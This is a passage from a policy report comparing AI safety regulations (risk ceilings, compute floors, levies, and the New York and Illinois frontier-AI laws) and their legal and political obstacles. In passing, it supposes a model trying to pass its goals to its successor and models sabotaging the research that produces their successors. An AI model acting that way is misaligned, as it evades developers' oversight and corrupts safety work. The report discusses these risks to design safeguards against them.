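The AI Futures Project would base the law on such estimates. Outside assessors with the same access as an employee would estimate the existential risk from each company's operations over a coming period. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates, using the same weights for every company, and require each company to keep its average below a ceiling.

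Its example ceiling of about 1% a month comes from the 18-month scenario that Gan also uses, in which greater caution cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. The AI Futures Project thinks a risk ceiling could achieve this reduction while keeping the United States ahead of China. Three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month would together reach a total risk of 40% after 17 months. But if the rule lengthened the period to 30 months, the same ceiling would allow a total risk of 60%. The law would therefore need either a limit on total risk as well or a monthly ceiling that fell as the period lengthened.

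Even a 1% monthly risk is enormous by the standards of other industries. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A 1% monthly risk is about 14,000 times higher per hour, and the possible harm includes human extinction. The AI Futures Project warns that companies might struggle to keep the risk even that low, because one training run could produce a far more capable model than expected.

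It still prefers the ceiling to a fixed share of compute because a fixed share causes most of its delay early. In Gan's model, research with the same compute is ten times faster at the end of the dangerous period than at the start. An advance that takes ten months early on might take one month later. A rule that halved the speed of research throughout would add ten months to the early advance but only one to the late one. The AI Futures Project wants more of the delay at the end, when models are most dangerous and can also help most with safety research. Gan finds that safety spending does the most good early. If both are right, a regulator should require heavy safety spending at the start and slow capability research near the end, rather than require the same share throughout.

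A ceiling on assessed risk also rewards precautions that don't count toward a spending floor. A company that caught a model trying to pass its goals to its successor could reduce its assessed risk by withdrawing the model, choosing a safer design that costs more to run, or giving a named manager the power to shut down internal models.

A simpler rule would bar companies from automating AI research with models less than nine months old. The AI Futures Project expects this rule to allow faster progress than the compute minimums at low capability and slower progress at high capability. It would also delay when models could sabotage the research that produces their successors. Auditors would have to check when each model finished training and whether its work counted as AI research, but they would not have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

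The risk estimates are the weakest part of the ceiling. If three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.2%, 0.8% and 4%, the average would be about 1.7%, well above the ceiling. If the government dropped the most worried assessor, the average would fall to 0.5%. Companies would press for lenient assessors, and a hostile government could choose harsh ones. Nobody could prove that an assessor's judgment was biased, whereas a false compute report leaves evidence. METR's existing risk report avoids this problem by giving no numerical estimates.

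The scheme could also fail if it pays assessors in the wrong way. *Both eyes open* (2023) models a market of private regulators who earn a bounty when they catch unsafe companies. In the model, none of the regulators invests in high-quality tools, and AI companies behave as they would have without the market.

### What a regulator needs to know

| Measure | What the regulator must know | How it could work with a floor or levy |
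|---|---|---|
| Compute floor | Total compute, and which work is safety research or meets the publication rule | A levy could pay for the auditors |
| Safety levy | The size of the levy base, and which projects deserve grants | It could fund outside research alongside a floor |
| Research credit | Which work is safety research, and what the company spent before | Apply it only to spending above the floor |
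| Customer credit | Which products are safe | A levy could pay for better tests |
| Liability | Who caused the damage, and what it cost | Keep companies liable even if they meet the floor |
| Testing and approval | The expected harm and benefit, and how much a test will reveal | A levy could pay for the testing |
| Minimum age for research models | When training finished, and which work is AI research | A floor could reserve compute for safety |
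| Risk ceiling | The chance of a catastrophe at each company in the coming months | A floor could support long-term research |

A tax credit needs the most care when the law already sets a minimum for safety spending. A 25% credit on the $3.75 billion of compute that the hypothetical developer must devote to safety would cost taxpayers about $0.94 billion and pay for nothing beyond what the law already requires. A credit only on spending above that level would discourage companies that already spend more from cutting back to the minimum, as some did in India.

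Liability and a spending floor make up for each other's weaknesses. A company that must pay for accidents has a reason to use what its safety researchers find, and a spending floor funds research on disasters too large for any company to compensate for. But Arbel expects good safety practices to become the standard of "reasonable care" in negligence cases, so a developer might argue that meeting the floor proves it was careful. The law should rule out that defence. Otherwise, a company could do the required research, ignore the results and avoid paying for the harm.

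A ceiling also works well with a floor. The AI Futures Project worries that companies would focus on keeping risk low over the next few months and neglect alignment research that takes years. A floor would keep money and compute in that research, and it would still apply if companies won over the assessors. A government could introduce the floor first, since auditors can already measure most of what it requires, and add the ceiling once independent assessors reached similar estimates for the same company.

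## Has any government adopted such a measure, and what stands in the way?

As of late 2026, no government is known to require AI developers to spend a minimum share of their money or compute on safety, or to reserve the proceeds of an AI levy for safety research. The AI tax bills before Congress would spend their revenue on other things. New York and Illinois have come closest, with laws that will make the largest developers pay for their own regulators from January 2027.

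### Fees that pay for regulators

In March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. It charges companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and that, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the year before. These companies must file a disclosure statement and pay their share of the cost of administering the law to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The money supports a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will receive incident reports and risk summaries, and none of it pays for research.

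The Act divides the cost "in pro rata shares" but doesn't define what the shares are proportional to. Suppose the office costs $10 million a year and five developers qualify. If the shares were equal, each would pay $2 million, while shares based on revenue would put most of the cost on the largest companies. For the invented developer, $2 million is 0.01% of revenue, and a 1% levy would cost it 100 times as much. A state budget bill, the New York State Assembly's *A09008*, provided for similar charges on virtual-currency businesses, which the department also oversees.

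Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which became law on 6 July 2026, has a similar fee. The state's emergency management agency will estimate its costs for the year, divide them among the large developers and add any deficit from earlier years. Developers that break the law's main requirements face fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation. The fines go into an Attorney General's fund, and the Act doesn't reserve them for safety research.

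An earlier version of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have created a Frontier Model Division with the power to charge developers fees. The fees would have gone into a dedicated fund, but the division could have spent them only with the legislature's approval, the same weakness that left the American nuclear waste fund unspent. When legislators passed the bill in August 2024 as the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, its official summary listed annual audits and a Board of Frontier Models but no fee. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it while acknowledging the risks, according to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly. His veto of that version is weak evidence of whether he would have accepted a fee.

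California's later law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), requires safety frameworks and incident reports. It also provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers that depends on money from the state budget.

The European Union's Digital Services Act charges online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU for the cost of supervising them. The European Commission divides this cost mainly according to how many users each service has, but no company pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income. A company that makes a loss therefore pays nothing, and the others cover its share. This cap would work badly for AI, because some of the largest developers reportedly make no profit. Even if the invented developer made a profit of $2 billion on its $20 billion of revenue, it would owe at most $1 million. The EU's AI Act, which regulates frontier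 models, has no equivalent fee.

Meta and TikTok challenged their first platform fees, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set them. The Commission had used those decisions to set its method for counting users, but the judges held that it should have done so in a delegated act, a kind of regulation that the European Parliament or the member states can block. They didn't reject the duty to pay, and they left the fees in place for up to a year to let the Commission correct the procedure. An AI levy could face the same problem if officials decided how to count tokens or compute without the proper authority.

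| Charge | Who pays | How officials set the amount | What the money pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, from 2027 | Large frontier developers | Pro rata share of actual costs | The AI oversight office |
| Illinois, from 2027 | Large frontier developers | Pro rata share of estimated costs, plus past deficits | Administering the law |
| California's SB 1047, earlier version | Developers of covered models | The division would have set the fees | Carrying out the bill, if legislators approved |
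| EU Digital Services Act | Very large platforms and search engines | Supervision costs, divided mainly by users and capped by profit | The Commission's supervision |

### Duties that cost money without fixing a share

Developers will probably spend more on obeying these laws than on the fees. DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a core template shared by the California, New York and Illinois laws. Large developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect their models from theft and respond to serious incidents.

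Illinois goes further by requiring an independent audit every year from 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The developer pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the findings, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. Auditors can see unredacted documents, though the developer may require them to work on its premises and forbid them to take copies. The developer must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days.

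The auditors will check whether a company followed its framework and published what it should, but not whether it spent enough on safety. If an audit cost the hypothetical developer $10 million, that would be less than 0.1% of its R&D budget, and it would pay for verification rather than new safety methods.

These laws could still turn a voluntary pledge into a legal duty. In New York and Illinois, the attorney general can seek a fine when a large developer breaks its own framework. A company whose framework promised 20% of its compute to safety could therefore be fined for falling short, so a cautious lawyer would advise leaving the percentage out. But a $1 million fine is trivial compared with the $3.4 billion the hypothetical developer would have to add to meet a one-third floor. The company could also drop the promise, provided that it published the change and its reasons within 30 days.

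New York's law may be more useful for disclosure because it allows the oversight office to consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. The office might use this power to ask how much compute each developer devotes to safety, which would give legislators a baseline before they set any minimum. Developers could argue that the question goes beyond the Act's purpose, since none of its requirements concerns budgets.

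### Tax or fee?

American law treats a fee for regulating a company differently from a tax that pays for something of general benefit. The New York and Illinois charges look like fees because they cover the cost of overseeing the companies that pay them. A levy for safety research looks more like a tax. At the federal level, the distinction matters less if Congress passes the levy, because Congress has broad power to tax. An agency couldn't create such a levy on its own.

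In a U.S. state, whether a levy is classed as a tax or a fee can decide whether it passes. California's Supreme Court ruled in 1997 that a charge on companies linked to lead pollution was a regulatory fee, even though it paid for testing and treating children, so a simple majority of legislators could approve it. In 2010, voters passed Proposition 26, which reclassified many such charges as taxes that need a two-thirds majority. The exceptions include reasonable charges for inspections and audits. California could probably still fund an AI inspectorate through a charge passed by simple majority, but a levy for alignment research would probably need two-thirds.

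A spending or compute floor raises no revenue, so it avoids this question. Congress could enact one under its power to regulate interstate commerce. Congress already requires health insurers to spend a minimum share of premiums on medical claims.

### How much can Congress leave to an agency?

In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court considered a charge on telecommunications companies that helps pay for phone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect enough to provide "sufficient" support but left the rate to the agency, which adjusts it every quarter. The challengers argued that Congress had given away its power to tax.

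The Court upheld the charge by six votes to three. The majority found that the law gave the FCC enough guidance because it identified who should benefit and which services could qualify. The majority also read the word "sufficient" to mean that the FCC had to raise as much as the programme needed and no more. The dissenters objected that Congress had set no rate or cap.

The ruling helps the case for a safety levy, but "sufficient" would be a much vaguer limit for AI. The FCC can estimate the cost of connecting a rural school, but nobody knows how much research would make AI safe, as the wide range of Jones's results illustrates. Congress could avoid most of this difficulty by setting the rate itself and listing the kinds of research the money may support.

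The AI Futures Project's compute floor would need similar care, because its percentage would rise over time. Congress could set a range of 5–25% and state what evidence would justify each increase. The AI Futures Project also accepts that creating an agency that can compel audits may take an act of Congress, so a president might not be able to introduce the whole scheme alone.

Congress would also have to define safety research clearly. After *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), federal courts no longer defer to an agency's interpretation simply because a law is ambiguous. If Congress used the phrase "safety research" without defining it, judges might end up deciding whether training from human feedback counts. Congress could give that decision to an agency, but would need to do so explicitly.

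In the telecommunications case, a private non-profit company calculates how much the programme needs, and the Court accepted this because the FCC has the final say. An independent foundation could probably recommend a safety fund's budget and choose researchers under the same arrangement. Letting it set the levy without government approval would be much riskier.

### What a state can require

State laws face federal opposition. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) names the New York and California laws as possible targets. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration would have to win in court or persuade Congress to override the states. In a later policy framework, Trump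 called for overriding state laws on AI development, among others.

Even if Congress does nothing, the Constitution limits a state levy to a fair share of the business connected with that state. If New Yorkers accounted for 6% of the hypothetical developer's sales, a 1% New York levy could raise $12 million from it, compared with $200 million if the levy applied to all its revenue.

A state compute floor would affect research in other states. In 2023, the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from the offspring of tightly confined pigs, although most of the affected farms were elsewhere. A state could argue that a compute floor likewise sets conditions for products sold to its residents. But a farmer can raise some pigs to California's standard and sell the rest in other states, whereas a developer has one research programme for all its customers, so one state's floor would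 in practice apply to the whole company.

### Can the law make companies publish their research?

Companies could challenge the AI Futures Project's publication rule under the First Amendment, which restricts the government's power to compel speech as well as to prohibit it. Some federal appeals courts have treated computer code as speech. Courts are more lenient towards laws that make businesses disclose plain facts about their products, such as those on a warning label, but publishing research code would disclose much more than that.

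Companies could also claim compensation for lost trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution protects trade secrets as property. However, it rejected Monsanto's claim for pesticide data the company had submitted when the law already allowed the government to disclose it. A publication rule would therefore be safer from such claims if it applied only to research that began after the law took effect.

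Giving companies a realistic alternative would also help. They could donate compute to safety nonprofits, which the proposal already allows, or let auditors examine the work in private. New York and Illinois reduce the legal risk by letting developers redact trade secrets from published documents if they keep the full versions for five years. Redaction works for a safety report, but it would weaken the compute floor's deterrent.

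### What companies and the White House support

OpenAI and Anthropic both approved of the Illinois law, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*. Their support shows that they can accept audits and a small fee, but it is weak evidence that they would accept a 25% floor, which would cost them far more.

In June 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* asked Congress to turn the three states' approach into a national law and then override state rules on the same risks. OpenAI wants companies to evaluate severe risks, publish frameworks, report incidents and undergo annual audits. Its list of minimum requirements doesn't include devoting a share of spending or compute to safety.

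OpenAI does ask Congress to fund CAISI, which could then give grants to universities and organisations that assess AI systems. CAISI would test the most capable models before release but could not block them. If it missed its deadline, even for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. The amount of testing would therefore depend heavily on CAISI's budget, which Congress could cut. A federal law that completely overrode the New York and Illinois laws would also end the fees that developers must pay there.

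In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These all cost money, but the reported commitments do not include a minimum safety budget or payments into a research fund. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court.

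Trump has also spoken against restraining AI. That month, the Associated Press reported his promise never to "stifle" AI, and CBS News quoted him saying the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". These remarks concern the pace of AI, not safety funding, so they are a serious obstacle to a compute floor meant to slow capability research. They are less of an obstacle to a 1% levy or a larger budget for CAISI, which would barely slow anyone, although Trump might oppose a new charge for other reasons.

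### Would developers leave?

A developer may avoid a tax on data centres by building them abroad, but that would not exempt it from a law that applies wherever it has customers. New York's law covers models that operate even partly in the state, so a developer that trained its model in Texas would still have to pay the fee if New Yorkers used it. Congress could similarly apply a floor to the worldwide compute of every large developer that sells AI in the United States.

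Suppose half of the hypothetical developer's revenue comes from American customers. It would give up $10 billion a year in sales if it left the American market to avoid moving $3.21 billion of compute into safety, so it would probably stay. A foreign company with few American customers might leave, and one that gives its models away has little revenue to lose.

Enforcement would be harder abroad. An American regulator can demand the worldwide accounts of a company that does business in the United States, but another country's government might refuse to let auditors into a data centre. New York's revenue threshold also excludes smaller developers, whose free models Americans could still download. Lowering the threshold would bring more of them under the law, but a state would struggle to collect a fee from a company with no American office or bank account.

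### Would China gain?

The strongest political objection to a compute floor is that American developers would slow down while Chinese ones continued at full speed. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by about four to eight months. It responds to the objection by arguing that much of China's progress comes from using American algorithms and from distillation (training a model on the answers of a stronger one). Slower American progress would leave Chinese companies with less to copy, and any models stolen would be less advanced. The AI Futures Project expects that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped completely.

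By these numbers, China would advance at roughly half the present American pace without new American work to copy. If American companies stopped, China would take 12 months to close a six-month lead. If they slowed to a quarter of their present speed, and China still advanced at half the present American speed, the lead would last about two years. If they kept to at least half their present speed, the lead wouldn't shrink. These estimates are rough because Chinese companies would still have some American work to copy, and they might discover better methods or obtain more chips.

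Security could matter as much as speed. The AI Futures Project believes that American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined foreign government. If China can steal a new model soon after an American company trains it, racing ahead gains the United States little. Companies that slowed down while improving their security might end up with a larger lead. A compute floor wouldn't ensure this, especially if security spending didn't count towards the minimum. Its publication rule would also give some advances away.

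The AI Futures Project hopes China might adopt similar limits, since it also has reason to fear losing control of AI. If China didn't, the United States could speed up again before losing its lead. That would require good intelligence about Chinese progress and a government willing to act on it quickly. Being able to speed up would also weaken the floor as a safety measure, because officials would be most tempted to suspend the floor when both countries were close to building the most dangerous systems.
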